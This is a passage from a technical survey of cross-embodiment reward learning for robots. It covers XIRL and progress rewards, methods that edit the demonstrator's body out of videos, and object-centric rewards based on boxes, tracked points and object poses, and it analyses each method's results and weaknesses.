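The block task comes from X-MAGICAL, a benchmark that Zakka and colleagues released with XIRL. Besides the long stick, short stick and gripper, it has a medium stick, whose demonstrations average 59.9 steps. The researchers made 1,000 successful demonstrations for each of the four bodies by training a policy on the true reward and discarding its failures.

Zakka and colleagues held out one body at a time, trained the encoder on the other three, and used the reward to train a policy for the missing body. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds and tested the policies over 50 episodes. They compared XIRL with three other learned rewards:

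- a classifier trained to recognise the last frame of a demonstration;
- the feature spaces of Gupta and colleagues, with states paired by time step;
- single-camera time-contrastive features, with the reward based on distance to the goal.

In the learning curves, XIRL did significantly better than all three on the held-out bodies. It also learned at least as quickly as a policy trained on the true reward. The true reward stays at zero until a block enters the zone, while XIRL can reward a robot for approaching a block or starting to push it.

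Two of the baselines were at a disadvantage. Pairing by time step assumes that the bodies move at equal speeds, but they were chosen to differ. The time-contrastive baseline lacked the second camera that Sermanet and colleagues had found very important. The results are good evidence that XIRL works on this task, but weaker evidence of how much better it is than a well-suited alternative.

The four tests also differ in difficulty. When one stick is left out of training, the encoder still trains on two others of different lengths. Only the gripper test requires transfer to a new shape with an extra action. All four use the same overhead camera, so none tests transfer to a new viewpoint.

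*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Mattson, Aribandi and Brown, 2024) reproduced the medium-stick result with only 200 successful demonstrations from each training body. The policy consistently delivered all three blocks and again did better than one trained on the true reward. In one successful run, the XIRL reward stayed positive even when the agent moved away from the zone to fetch more blocks. A reward for being near the zone would have fallen then, so this encoder had learned something closer to task progress.

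### Human videos and a simulated arm

Zakka and colleagues also trained XIRL on real videos of people pushing a puck, then used the reward to teach a simulated Sawyer robot arm the same task. The arm needed less experience to learn with this reward than with the sparse true reward. It also learned faster than with Reinforcement Learning from Videos (RLV), an earlier method that requires people to pair human and robot frames. The RLV learning curve came from that method's original paper, which used a different implementation of the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the comparison is only approximate.

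On a drawer-opening task, the researchers plotted the reward without training a policy. When the arm reached the drawer but collided with it, the true reward stayed at zero, while XIRL gave partial credit. This could help a robot learn to reach for the drawer, but it also means the arm's position can raise the reward while the drawer stays shut.

XIRL also used 93 real videos of people moving five pens into one cup and then another with nine kinds of manipulator, including bare hands, tweezers and kitchen tongs. Average times ranged from 10.8 to 38.1 seconds, depending on the manipulator. In one example, leaving the pens in the first cup earned about half the reward of finishing the task. The encoder had trained on all nine manipulators, so these videos did not test whether the reward transfers to a new one. No robot learned from this reward, and none of the paper's other experiments trained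 a policy on a real robot.

### Progress rewards in 2025 and 2026

Many later methods learn progress from elapsed time within each video, without comparing videos. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict (v − u)/(T − 1) from two frames, where u and v are the frames' positions in the video and T is the number of frames. This value is negative when the frames are in reverse order, which rules out the reversal that cycle-consistency allows. During reinforcement learning, the reward for each step is the network's prediction for the previous frame and the new one.

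With 100 robot videos per task and a signal for success, TimeRewarder did better than every other learned reward on nine of ten simulated manipulation tasks. Transfer from human videos was more limited. On three tasks, success rates were low with either 20 human videos or one robot video alone, but much higher with both. The human videos helped, but the reward still needed a demonstration by the target robot.

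Elapsed time is a poor guide when a task involves moving back and forth. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches towards a drawer, puts something inside and then withdraws. The hand looks the same when it is reaching in, four steps from the end, and when it is withdrawing, one step from the end. A network given single frames will predict the average, 2.5 steps, for both. A network given several recent frames could distinguish them.

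Stalls and mistakes cause more trouble, because the time labels keep rising while the task stands still or goes backwards. *UR-VC* (2026) corrects the labels by pooling them across similar states in different episodes. If the same half-folded shirt appears 30% of the way through one video and 50% of the way through another, pooling gives both frames a label nearer 40%. In 150 real folding demonstrations, 98% of frames had a close enough match for this to work. Using the correction across different bodies would require features that match the same state on each body, which is the problem XIRL addresses.

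TimeRewarder treats reversed pairs of frames as examples of things going wrong. Removing these pairs hurt performance on tasks where failed grasps were common. But *ProgressFlip* (2026) points out that a reversed success does not look like a real failure, so rewards trained this way still overestimate progress in unfamiliar states. For example, a reversed video of pouring shows liquid rising back into the bottle, whereas a real failure might leave a puddle on the table. ProgressFlip instead learns from moments when a person steps in to correct the robot, which provide real failures and recoveries.

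*Yuheng* (2026) criticizes rewards like XIRL's more directly, because distances between embeddings often have no calibrated scale from 0 to 1 and become less reliable when the viewpoint, lighting or robot changes. Yuheng compares the robot's video with reference frames that mark known stages of the task, and trains on labels based on meaning rather than elapsed time. This makes the intended stages explicit, but requires references and labels that XIRL doesn't need.

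Researchers now also use alignment to train policies directly. *HOST* (2026) matches frames using cycle-consistency and a search for a path that never goes backwards in time, then trains a policy to predict the matched frames. *Frame-Level Temporal Alignment for Human-to-Robot Visual Adaptation* (2026) matches frames by visual similarity, while favoring similar positions in the video and penalizing backward jumps. *BATCH* (2026) studies whether aligned human and robot trajectories improve a policy trained on both. The order constraints in the first two would also be useful in a reward, since they address the reversal problem.

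### When to align by progress

XIRL is a good choice when several bodies complete the same task at different speeds and nobody has paired the frames of their videos. It trains its encoder before the robot starts learning, and it doesn't need videos of the target robot. If only the camera will change and two synchronised cameras are available, time-contrastive training is simpler because frames recorded at the same moment are the correct pairs.

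Every demonstration has to succeed. XIRL's performance collapses when the demonstrations include failed attempts, partly because the final frames of those attempts also earn high rewards. The videos should also end as soon as the task is complete, since the goal embedding is an average of their last frames. If every video ends with the demonstrator retracting its arm, the retracted arm becomes part of the goal.

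When there are videos of only one body, human preferences can provide some of the missing information. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) used human preferences to learn rewards from the short stick alone, on two other tasks in the X-MAGICAL environment. The rewards transferred to the gripper on one task and the medium stick on the other, with success rates comparable to those from the true reward.

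Good alignment on successful videos is not enough to trust the reward. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) explains that when every test video advances steadily to success, real progress cannot be distinguished from elapsed time. The test videos should therefore include failures, pauses and reversals, even though XIRL's training videos should not include failures.

Finally, the demonstrations need to follow the same order of steps. If some people set a table by placing the plate first and others place the cup first, a frame with only a plate has no exact counterpart in the second group's videos. The encoder may correctly learn to treat "only a plate" and "only a cup" as the same stage, or it may match the frames by hand position instead. Grouping the videos by order and aligning only within each group would avoid having to match such frames, but each group would then need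 demonstrations from several bodies.

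## Editing the demonstrator's body out of the video

An encoder that aligns videos by progress can still respond to the demonstrator's arm, because the arm is in almost every frame. Another approach is to edit the picture before the reward is computed, so that the demonstrator's body is no longer in it. Researchers use three operations:

- Translation turns each image of a person into an image of a robot in the same situation. It assumes that every human image has one robot counterpart and that a network can find it.
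- Masking covers the body with a plain patch. It assumes that the rest of the picture shows enough to judge the task.
- Inpainting removes the body and fills the gap with a guess at what was behind it. It assumes that the guess is right wherever the task depends on it. Some methods then draw a robot in the gap, which also assumes that the robot could do the task with the person's movements.

### Translating a person into a robot

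Smith, Dhawan and colleagues (2019), in *AVID*, used translation to teach a real Sawyer arm to operate a coffee machine and to fetch a cup from a drawer. Their translator was CycleGAN, which needs no matched pairs of human and robot images. It trains a network G to turn human images x into robot images, and a network F to turn robot images y into human ones. A discriminator D learns to tell real robot images from G's output by raising the quantity

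E[log D(y) + log(1 − D(G(x)))],

while G learns to lower it. Another discriminator does the same for F. A further loss penalises any change to an image after a round trip through both networks:

E[‖x − F(G(x))‖₁ + ‖y − G(F(y))‖₁],

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between pixels. Without this loss, G could produce the same convincing robot image for every input.

Smith and colleagues assume a one-to-one mapping between human and robot images, and their human and robot videos showed similar arm shapes from similar viewpoints. The losses alone don't determine the right mapping. If cups appear equally often on the left and right of the robot images, G could move every cup to the opposite side and F could move it back. The round trip would recover the original image perfectly, but the translated image would reverse the task, as in the earlier example of matched features.

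Unequal progress causes the same problem for image translation as for feature matching. Suppose 30% of the human images show the cup in the coffee machine, but only 3% of the robot images do. For the translated images to match the distribution of robot images perfectly, the translation must remove the cup from the machine in at least 90% of the human images that show it there.

A robot moving at random rarely puts a cup anywhere useful, so the researchers staged some of its images by hand. They changed the scene six times for the coffee task, for example by placing the cup in the gripper, and 11 times for the drawer task. They also filmed people moving around without attempting the task.

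### Turning translated images into a reward

AVID's reward uses only a few of the translated frames. A person picks the frames where each stage of the task ends, and the translated versions of those frames become the instruction images. For coffee making, these show the robot holding the cup, the cup in the machine, and the gripper at the button. A separate classifier for each stage learns to recognise its instruction images, with all other robot images as negative examples. The reward is the logarithm of the classifier's probability, so a probability of 0.8 gives a reward of −0.22 and a probability of 0.01 gives −4.6.

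At first, all of this classifier's positive examples are translated images, while thousands of its negative examples are real photographs. It could therefore learn to recognise the translator's artefacts instead of the finished stage. It could also accept real images that only resemble success.

A person corrects these errors. When the classifier's probability passes 0.8, the robot stops and the person presses a key to mark success or failure. The robot's own camera image becomes a positive example after a success and a negative example after a failure. After a failure, the robot also moves randomly nearby while the person labels several more images. If the probability stays below 0.8, the robot returns to the previous stage and tries again without a label from the person.

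The person pressed a key 131 times for coffee making and 126 times for cup retrieval. The final rewards therefore depend on labels from the target robot's attempts as well as on human videos. The translator also trains on that robot's images, so a different robot would need a new translator.

The arm succeeded in 8 of 10 trials at coffee making and 7 of 10 at cup retrieval. The gripper only had to come within 5 cm above the coffee button, where a pre-programmed movement could press it. A version that learned from the full translated videos failed all 10 trials on each task.

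Those zeros may have causes other than bad translations. The full-video version used no reward and instead inferred the actions between frames and copied them. The same method scored 0 of 10 on both tasks even when Smith and colleagues gave it real videos of the robot. Much of AVID's advantage may therefore come from dividing the task into stages, retrying them and asking a person for feedback.

The translations had visible faults. The gripper was in the wrong place in the instruction image for pressing the coffee button, and the cup was deformed in the last image for cup retrieval. The misplaced gripper is probably the more serious fault, because the gripper's position defines the button-pressing stage. A classifier trained on that image could reward the robot for hovering beside the button until a person marked the attempt as a failure.

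### Replacing pixels with keypoints

*Learning by Watching* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2021) kept the translation step but stopped computing the reward from translated pixels. It replaced CycleGAN with MUNIT, which splits an image into content and style, and combined the content of each human image with a robot style. A second network then reduced each translated image to keypoints, which are positions in the picture. This network learned the keypoints without labels by rebuilding one frame from another, moving only the features around the keypoints, so they tend to settle on things that move, such as the arm and the object.

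Let z(t) be the keypoints in the robot's image at time t, and d(p) those in frame p of the translated demonstration. The reward is a weighted sum of two terms:

r₁ = −minₚ ‖z(t) − d(p)‖

r₂ = −minₚ ‖[z(t+1) − z(t)] − [d(p+1) − d(p)]‖

The first term, r₁, is high when the keypoints are arranged as they are in some frame of the demonstration. The second, r₂, is high when they move as they do between some pair of consecutive frames. Neither depends on where in the demonstration the match occurs. A robot that stays in the demonstrator's starting position gets the maximum r₁, and also the maximum r₂ if the demonstrator ever pauses.

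Xiong and colleagues tested the reward on simulated robots, with ten episodes per task. They compared it with two classifier rewards, one trained on real images of the robot and the other on CycleGAN translations, as in AVID. They used the same reinforcement learning algorithm with all three rewards, replacing AVID's planner.

| Reward | Demonstrations | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Closing a drawer | Coffee making |
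|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, robot images | 35 robot videos | 100% | 100% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Classifier, translated images | 15 human videos | 100% | 60% | 0% | 50% | 40% |
| Keypoints, translated images | 1 human video | 100% | 100% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

Comparing the two classifiers gives a rough idea of how much translation hurt performance. The gap was as large as 40 percentage points on pushing, although the translated version also had fewer demonstrations. In one pushing video, CycleGAN erased the red cube that the robot had to push.

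The keypoint reward did better than either classifier on three of the five tasks and at least as well on the other two. Some of this improvement may come from the translator, MUNIT, since Xiong and colleagues changed the translator as well as the reward. The objects and targets also started in the same places every time, which makes positions in the image easier to compare.

Some keypoints track the arm, so the reward still depends on the body. Keypoints also don't fix translations between very different poses. Xiong and colleagues say their method, like earlier ones based on translation, needs the human and robot arms to be in similar poses.

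### Removing both bodies

The human and robot don't need to look alike if neither is in the picture. Bahl, Gupta and Pathak (2022), in *Human-to-Robot Imitation in the Wild*, introduced a method called WHIRL that erases both before comparing their videos. It first estimates the person's hand movements from one video and converts them into a rough plan for the robot. It then improves the plan by trial and error:

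1. The robot tries variations of the plan and films each attempt.
2. An inpainting network erases the robot from these videos and the person from the demonstration, filling the gaps with pixels from other frames.
3. An action-recognition network turns each whole video into an embedding Φ. The cost of an attempt R, given the human video V, is ‖Φ(V) − Φ(R)‖₂.
4. The policy trains on the ten attempts with the lowest costs, and the process repeats.

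The reward is the negative of the cost. Embedding the whole video also allows the person and robot to work at different speeds. The goal of a separate exploration policy is to make two inpainted frames from the same attempt differ as much as possible. Since the robot has been erased from both frames, a large difference should mean something else in the scene has moved.

On a real mobile robot, WHIRL opened and closed drawers in 83% of trials and doors in 92%. Without erasing the bodies from the video, it succeeded in 47% and 53%, not far above the 43% and 40% the initial plans achieved. Bahl and colleagues suggest that without this step, the video network focused too much on the person and the robot.

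On the drawer task, complete failures had the highest average cost, followed by partial successes, such as opening the wrong drawer, and then full successes. The reward ranked these groups correctly on average, though even full successes had a cost well above zero.

*VIEW* (2024) describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce this reward on a different robot arm, the UR10. No public code was available, so the researchers wrote their own version. The inpainting network failed to remove the robot from some frames, even after they fine-tuned it on 400 images of the UR10.

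An arm left visible in one frame and missing from the next looks like a change in the scene, so the robot sometimes earned a high exploration reward without moving the object. The main reward also barely distinguished picking up the object from finishing the task, so the robot often learned only to pick it up. The researchers switched to a reward based on the object's tracked position, which the next section covers.

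This failure doesn't refute the original results, since the robot and software were different, but it does show how much the reward depends on the inpainting network. Even with perfect inpainting, the reward could be wrong. *VIEW* notes that an action-recognition network could give a high reward to a robot that moved a kettle instead of a cup, because both videos show something being moved.

### Masking a fixed part of the picture

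A camera on the wrist makes the body easier to hide, because the hand stays in roughly the same part of the image. In *Giving Robots a Hand*, Kim, Wu and Finn (2023) fastened a camera to a person's forearm with two rubber bands and mounted the same camera on a robot arm. They blacked out the top 36 of the 100 rows of pixels in every human and robot image. The black rectangle is the same in both, so its outline doesn't reveal which body is behind it.

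Their method trains policies without learning a reward. A network trained on robot data labels the human videos with actions by estimating which action would lead from one masked frame to the next. It can do this without seeing the gripper because the rest of the image still contains evidence of the action. When a hand lifts an object, for instance, the object stays fixed relative to the camera while a shadow forms underneath and nearby objects appear to shrink.

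| Training data | Success in new environments | Success on new, longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Robot demonstrations only | 5.2% | 0% |
| Robot demonstrations and robot play | 23.8% | 8.8% |
| Robot and CycleGAN-translated human demonstrations | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| Robot and masked human demonstrations | 63.6% | 58.8% |

In a separate comparison, removing the mask lowered the success rate from 54.3% to 24.3%. However, the mask also hides whether the gripper is open or closed, so the policies received this information as an extra input. Without that input, success fell to 28.6%, and a common failure was that the robot kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding.

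A reward computed from masked images could miss the same information. If success depends on whether the robot has let go of the cup, the reward may also need the gripper's state as an input. The method also works poorly when an object is so small that the mask hides it. Kim and colleagues give a rough limit of 1.5 cm on each side.

### Drawing a robot in the gap

Most of the recent work on inpainting also trains policies. A policy usually needs to see where its gripper is, so erasing the person's arm is not enough. *Phantom* (Lepert, Fang and Bohg, 2025) estimated the person's hand pose in each frame, inpainted the arm away, and drew a computer model of the robot with its gripper at the fingertips. It used a depth camera to work out which parts of the robot should be hidden behind objects. When the policy ran on a real robot, the same model was drawn over the robot in the camera image so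 that training and test images looked alike.

The policies learned without any robot data. In 25 attempts per task, they succeeded 92% of the time at putting a book in a container, 72% at stacking cups and 64% at tying a rope. Policies trained on unedited videos, or on videos with the arm blacked out and a red line drawn along it, never succeeded.

The policy often succeeded even when the background was poorly reconstructed. On a sweeping task in an unfamiliar room, success was 84% with a good inpainting network, 76% with a crude one that left visible marks, and 60% when a plain mask replaced the inpainting. All three versions included the drawn robot. Artefacts may do more harm when the edited video is used to learn a reward. A policy that copies actions has no incentive to reproduce an artefact, but a robot trained on a reward may learn to produce something that resembles one if this raises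 its score.

Later work has automated and extended this method. *HuRo* (2026) uses it to prepare human videos for pretraining vision-language-action models, policies that take images and written instructions as input. *Mitty* (2025) trains a video generator on more than 6,000 pairs of human and edited robot videos, after people filtered out poor edits. The generator learns to reproduce any errors they missed.

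*H2R-Grounder* (2025) starts with videos of real robots, so it doesn't need paired human and robot videos. It inpaints the robot arm out of each video, marks the gripper's position and direction, and trains a generator to put the arm back. The generator can then add a robot to a human video prepared in the same way.

Some recent papers focus on contact between the hand and the object. *DexStitch* (2026) points out that if the editor gets the depth order wrong, fingers that should curl behind an object appear in front of it. It chooses the order using estimates of where the hand touches the object. *Robotizing Human Videos with Physically Consistent Interactions* (2026) instead compares the depth of the inpainted scene with that of the drawn robot.

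*Bridging the Embodiment Gap* replaces the overlay with a generated video. It computes a task code from a written description, the hand's motion and the object's path, and an embodiment code from a still picture of the hand or gripper. Training minimizes an estimated upper bound on the mutual information between the two codes, and makes codes for the same task, or for the same body, more similar. Combining the task code from a person's demonstration with a robot's embodiment code produces a video of the robot doing the task.

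These videos scored better than Phantom's on a standard measure of realism (1,470 against 1,948, where lower is better). The evidence that they help robots is weaker. On a grasping task with a simulated humanoid, a policy trained on them had an average action error of 0.018 on held-out robot data, compared with 0.019 for a method that aligned human and robot data without editing. The paper reports no success rates for either.

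The task code as it stands would also be a poor basis for a reward. The hand's motion includes its speed and when it closes, so a reward that compared task codes could penalise a robot for working at a different pace from the demonstrator.

*NIL* (2025) does use generated video as a reward. It generates a video of a simulated robot performing a movement, then rewards the robot for producing a similar video. Part of the reward is how much the robot's outlines in the two videos overlap. This makes sense for learning to walk, where the body's movement is the task. In the block task, this part of the reward would favor a gripper in the right place even if the blocks were in the wrong place.

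| Work | Edit | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| AVID | Translates human images into robot images | Reward |
| Learning by Watching | Translates, then extracts keypoints | Reward |
| WHIRL | Inpaints both bodies away | Reward |
| NIL | Generates a robot video to compare with | Reward |
| Giving Robots a Hand | Masks a fixed part of the image | Policy |
| Phantom | Inpaints the person and draws a robot | Policy |
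| HuRo, DexStitch, Robotizing Human Videos | Inpaint the person and draw a robot | Data for training policies |
| Mitty, H2R-Grounder, Bridging the Embodiment Gap | Generate a robot video from a human one | Data for training policies |

High success rates for policies trained on edited videos are therefore only indirect evidence about rewards. They show that the videos contain enough information to choose actions, but not that a score computed from the videos would be higher for a robot's successes than for its failures.

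### What editing leaves behind

Editing changes how the demonstrator looks but usually keeps the original timing, as *RoboEdit* (2026) does by design. If an editor replaced the long stick with a gripper, the edited video would show a gripper delivering all three blocks by step 48, which the real gripper could not do. The reward has to handle timing separately, for instance by using only the ends of stages, as AVID does, or by aligning the edited videos by progress.

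The edited video also still shows how the demonstrator handled objects. Even if an inpainting network erased the long stick perfectly, three blocks would still slide into the zone side by side, and a classifier could tell from their motion which body had pushed them. Lepert and colleagues asked people to use only pinch grasps because the robots had two-fingered grippers. They also warn that a robot following a person's path may hit something the hand avoided.

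Contact is hard to edit because the pixels that need changing are next to the ones that matter most. The survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) warns that inpainting can alter the manipulated object or the area of contact. Changing a few pixels could make a hand that is only touching a cup appear to be holding it. The physical contact also differs, since skin and a metal gripper may move the same object differently.

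Editing also cannot recover what the camera did not record. Suppose a hand covers a block while pushing it over the edge of the zone. A network that fills the gap from earlier frames could show the block still outside the zone, or show empty floor. Either image might look convincing, but a reward trained on it would learn the wrong score for that moment.

Finally, editing can leave traces of the removed body. A mask in the shape of the robot hides its colour and texture but not its outline. *Shadow* (2025) reports that policies worked about as well when a silhouette replaced the robot in the image, with success of 99% against 97% on a simulated stacking task and 76% against 70% on a real one. The outline evidently kept enough information about the robot's pose for the policies to work, so a learned reward could use that information too.

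Blurred edges and flickering can also reveal which videos an editor has changed. WHIRL and Phantom reduce this problem by applying the same editor to the robot's videos, but a thick arm and a thin one may still leave different marks. Adding failed demonstrations, edited in the same way, also helps, as it does in third-person imitation. The tests described later, which swap bodies in a fixed scene, can show whether the reward still responds to any remaining differences.

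### Choosing an edit

Translation suits a single target robot whose arm looks and moves somewhat like a person's, filmed from a similar angle. It also requires robot images from every stage of the task. It is safest when the reward needs only a few translated images, because a person can then inspect each one for missing objects or misplaced grippers. Someone should also be available to correct the classifier during training.

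A fixed mask is the simplest choice when the camera is on the wrist and the important objects stay visible. If the camera shows the whole arm, a mask large enough to hide every possible pose would often hide the task too.

Inpainting both bodies away works better for tasks such as opening a drawer, where the result is large and easy to see without the arm. It doesn't require the two bodies to look alike, but the network must reliably erase each new robot. A useful check before training is to run the reward on videos in which the robot waves its arm without touching anything. If the score rises, the inpainting is not good enough.

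Drawing a robot in the demonstrator's place is mainly useful for training policies. A reward needs it only if the reward model requires a robot in its input images, or if the gripper's position is part of the goal. Otherwise, the drawing can introduce errors and puts a body back into the video.

No editing is necessary when only the final result matters and the person and the robot can both move out of view before the camera takes the picture that the reward will score. The negative examples should include pictures of the unfinished task with neither in view, or the reward may learn to treat any scene without them as a success.

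## Rewarding what happens to the objects

A photograph taken after the person and the robot have moved out of view shows only what they did to the objects. An object-centric reward applies the same idea to the whole task by scoring numerical data about the objects from a vision system or simulator.

### What to measure

Leaving out the body doesn't always leave out the camera. That depends on which numbers the reward uses.

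| Input | What it needs | After a change of camera |
|---|---|---|
| Images before and after the task | A clear view with both bodies out of the way | The images change |
| Boxes around objects, and the distances between them | An object detector | Positions and distances in the image change |
| Points tracked on an object | An outline of the object in the first frame, and a point tracker | The points' motion in the image changes |
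| Optical flow, the motion of every pixel between frames | Consecutive frames, and a way to remove the body's motion | The flow changes |
| Six-dimensional pose: three numbers for position and three for rotation | A 3D model of the object, usually a depth camera, and the camera's own position and angle | The pose relative to the table stays the same |

Optical flow is the easiest of these to mistake for an object-centric input. In *Trajectory Conditioned Cross-embodiment Skill Transfer*, Tang, Lou and colleagues (2025) track a sample of moving pixels through a human video, favouring those that move fastest in the first frame. The hand is usually moving then and the object is not, so many of the paths probably belong to the hand. They use the paths to generate a robot video, not to compute a reward, but a reward built on the same paths would partly score how the robot moved its arm.

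Pose is the only input in the table that stays the same when the camera moves, but a single pose can describe only a rigid object. Tracked points can also follow a cloth as it folds.

### One push seen by two cameras

In a simple camera model, a point appears at horizontal image position u = fX/Z, where X is the point's distance to the right of the camera's axis, Z is its distance in front of the camera, and f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose f is 500 and a robot pushes a block 10 cm across a table. One camera faces the table from the front, and the block moves towards a second camera at the side.

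| Camera | X and Z before | X and Z after | Motion in the image | Motion in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 0 cm, 100 cm | 10 cm, 100 cm | From 0 to 50 pixels | 10 cm to the right |
| Side | 20 cm, 100 cm | 20 cm, 90 cm | From 100 to 111 pixels | 10 cm towards the camera |

The image motion is 50 pixels from the front and 11 from the side, but the block moves 10 cm in both cases. A program given each camera's orientation can convert both measurements into the same displacement across the table.

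Suppose the front camera filmed the demonstration, and the reward penalises any difference in image motion between the demonstration and the robot's video. A robot filmed from the side gets a penalty of 39 for a perfect push and 50 for leaving the block alone, so the push still scores slightly better. With a camera on the far side of the table, a perfect push moves the block 50 pixels to the left. The penalty is then 100 for a perfect push, 50 for doing nothing and about zero for pushing the block the wrong way.

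Measuring in three dimensions avoids this reversal but introduces other errors. If the program's record of the side camera's angle is wrong by 10 degrees, a straight 10 cm push appears to drift 1.7 cm sideways.

### Boxes and relations

Kumar, Zamora and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Videos*, replaced the images in XIRL with boxes. Their method, GraphIRL, has four steps:

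1. A detector trained on YouTube videos draws boxes around the hand and the objects. Each box becomes a list of numbers: the coordinates of two corners, and the distances between the centres of the boxes.
2. The boxes become the nodes of a graph, with every node connected to every other. One small network encodes each box alone, and another encodes each pair of boxes. A third combines the results into a description of each object, and the average of these descriptions is the frame's embedding ψ.
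3. Training aligns the embeddings of different videos with temporal cycle-consistency, as in XIRL.
4. The reward has the same form as XIRL's, r(o) = −‖ψ(o) − g‖²/c, where o is the observation, g is the goal embedding and c is a scaling factor.

The boxes discard colour and texture, but the hand or gripper has its own box because some tasks make no sense without it. The reward can therefore still respond to where the hand or gripper is and how large it looks.

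Kumar and colleagues made a version of the X-MAGICAL block task with random block colours, shapes and sizes. They learned the reward from videos of three bodies in the plain version, then used it to train the fourth body in the varied one. With GraphIRL, the gripper succeeded in 58% of episodes and the long stick in 99%, compared with 35% and 56% with XIRL. The two methods did about equally well when the videos and the training environment had the same kind of blocks, so the boxes seem to help more with changes in how the scene looks than with the change of body.

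Kumar and colleagues also learned rewards from 162 to 256 human videos per task and used them to train a simulated xArm robot. On pushing a cube to a target, the arm succeeded 83% of the time with GraphIRL, 19% with XIRL and 51% with a hand-written reward. The hand-written reward measured only the cube's distance from the target, so the arm earned nothing for approaching the cube. GraphIRL could reward that approach because its graph included the gripper, which may explain some of its lead. The relations between boxes also mattered, since in a shorter training run success fell from 80% to 61% when a plain network took all the boxes as one list.

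The researchers then ran the trained policies on a real xArm, with 15 trials per task.

| Task | XIRL | Hand-written reward | GraphIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a cube to a target | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Reaching a target | 4 | 14 | 13 |
| Putting a peg in a box | 1 | 9 | 8 |

GraphIRL clearly beat XIRL, but it beat the hand-written reward on pushing by only two trials. All the training took place in simulation, where the program drew the boxes from exact object positions. The reward worked with these accurate boxes, but the results don't show how well it would work with a detector and a real gripper.

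### Tracked points on a real hand

In *Bridging the Human to Robot Dexterity Gap through Object-Oriented Rewards*, Guzey, Dai and colleagues (2024) computed their reward from video of a real robot. Their method, HuDOR, needs one video of a person doing the task, plus fingertip positions from a virtual-reality headset. The robot was a Kinova arm with an Allegro hand, which has four fingers and 16 joints.

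A segmentation model finds the object from a short description, such as "green music box", and a tracker follows points on it through the video. Let m(t) be the average position of the points at step t minus their average position in the first frame. The reward is

r(t) = −‖m_R(t) − m_H(t)‖,

where R stands for the robot's video and H for the human's. If the person has slid a card 40 pixels to the right by some step and the robot has slid it only 25, the reward for that step is −15.

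Comparing averages avoids the need to match individual points. The tracker may put its tenth point on the corner of the card in one video and near the middle in the other. Guzey and colleagues found that matching points directly gave an inconsistent reward for this reason.

Opening the music box involves a large rotation, so the reward for that task includes an extra term in m(t). This term takes the cross product of each point's current and original offsets from the centre, then averages the results. For a rigid turn in the plane of the image, the average is proportional to the sine of the angle. It can therefore distinguish a quarter turn from no turn, but it is zero for both a half turn and no turn. The reward for this task also uses only the last five frames.

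The robot starts by replaying the person's fingertip movements, which usually fails because its hand is shaped differently from the person's. It then learns corrections to these movements through reinforcement learning, with up to an hour of practice on the real robot. In ten trials per task with the object in different positions, the hand picked up bread 8 times, slid and picked up a card 7 times, and opened a music box 6 times. It slid a sheet of paper 17.3 cm on average. The best policy trained to copy 30 human demonstrations picked up the bread 3 times, failed every trial with the card and the music box, and moved the paper 12 cm.

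This is good evidence that the reward can transfer from a human hand to a robot hand. It isn't evidence that the reward transfers to a new camera viewpoint, because the person demonstrates in the robot's own workspace and the reward compares motion in pixels. The method also relies on knowing the robot well. For example, the researchers let the policy adjust only two directions of thumb movement for the card.

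### The pose of the object

With a six-dimensional pose, the reward no longer depends on the camera's angle, provided the pose estimates are accurate. Lum, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Human-Robot Embodiment Gap*, scan the object with a phone app, film one demonstration with a depth camera, and estimate the object's pose in every frame. They then train the robot in simulation to move the object along the same path. The reward at each step is

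r = exp(−α d), with d = Σ ‖T_goal kᵢ − T_obj kᵢ‖.

T_goal is the object's pose at that moment in the demonstration, and T_obj is its current pose. The kᵢ are three imaginary points attached to the object, each 20 cm from its origin along a different axis. The distance d is the sum of the three points' distances from their goal positions. Using points puts position and rotation on one scale, so nobody has to choose how to weight degrees against centimetres for each task.

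With their setting of α = 10 and distances in metres, an object 1 cm out of place has d = 0.03 and gets a reward of 0.74, while one 5 cm out of place gets 0.22. An object in the right place but turned by 10 degrees about one axis gets 0.50, because two of the three points are each 3.5 cm off. For an object such as a bottle, which looks the same from every side, removing the points away from its axis of symmetry stops the reward from penalising harmless turns about that axis.

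A Kuka arm with an Allegro hand ran the policies without further training. The seven tasks involved a snack box, a plate and a pitcher, and included pushing, pivoting an object against a fixed box, and putting the plate in a dish rack. The policies averaged about 92% over ten trials per task, with partial credit on the tasks that had several steps. Replaying the person's hand movements, adjusted for the object's starting position, averaged 55 percentage points lower.

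The robot also learned to hold the plate differently from the person, who lifted it with the ring and little fingers before grasping it. The Allegro hand is much larger and has no little finger, so the robot pivoted the plate with its ring finger and gripped it between the other two fingers. A reward for copying the person's hand would have discouraged this.

Lum and colleagues expect the method to work for other robots, since nothing in the reward is specific to the robot they used. But they tested only one arm and hand, and left simpler two-fingered grippers to future work.

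### Waypoints without a clock

Both HuDOR and the reward of Lum and colleagues compare the robot with the demonstration at the same time step, so a slower robot loses reward. Dan, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *X-Sim*, remove the clock. They also track object poses in a human video and train in simulation, but they reduce the path to a series of waypoints. The target changes only once the object is close enough to the current waypoint. The main part of the reward is

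r = [1 − tanh(k d_obj)] + [1 − tanh(a d_pos)] + [1 − tanh(b d_rot)] + 2i,

where d_obj is the distance from the robot's gripper to the object, d_pos and d_rot are the object's errors in position and rotation, i is the number of the current waypoint, and k, a and b are scaling factors. There are also small bonuses, such as one for finishing the task.

When the object reaches a waypoint, the next one becomes the target, and the object is far from its goal again. The two terms for the object's errors can then fall by at most 2 in total, but the 2i term rises by 2, so the robot never loses reward for making progress.

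Dan and colleagues used this reward to train a policy with full knowledge of the simulated scene, then used its successful runs to train a second policy that sees only camera images. They tested the second policy on a real Franka arm with five tasks: moving a mustard bottle, putting corn in a basket, putting a shoe on a rack, lining up two letters, and hanging a mug on a holder. Average task progress was about 30% higher than for methods that copy the person's hand. Copying the hand worked well for some kitchen tasks but poorly for the tabletop tasks, where the arm couldn't reproduce some of the movements.

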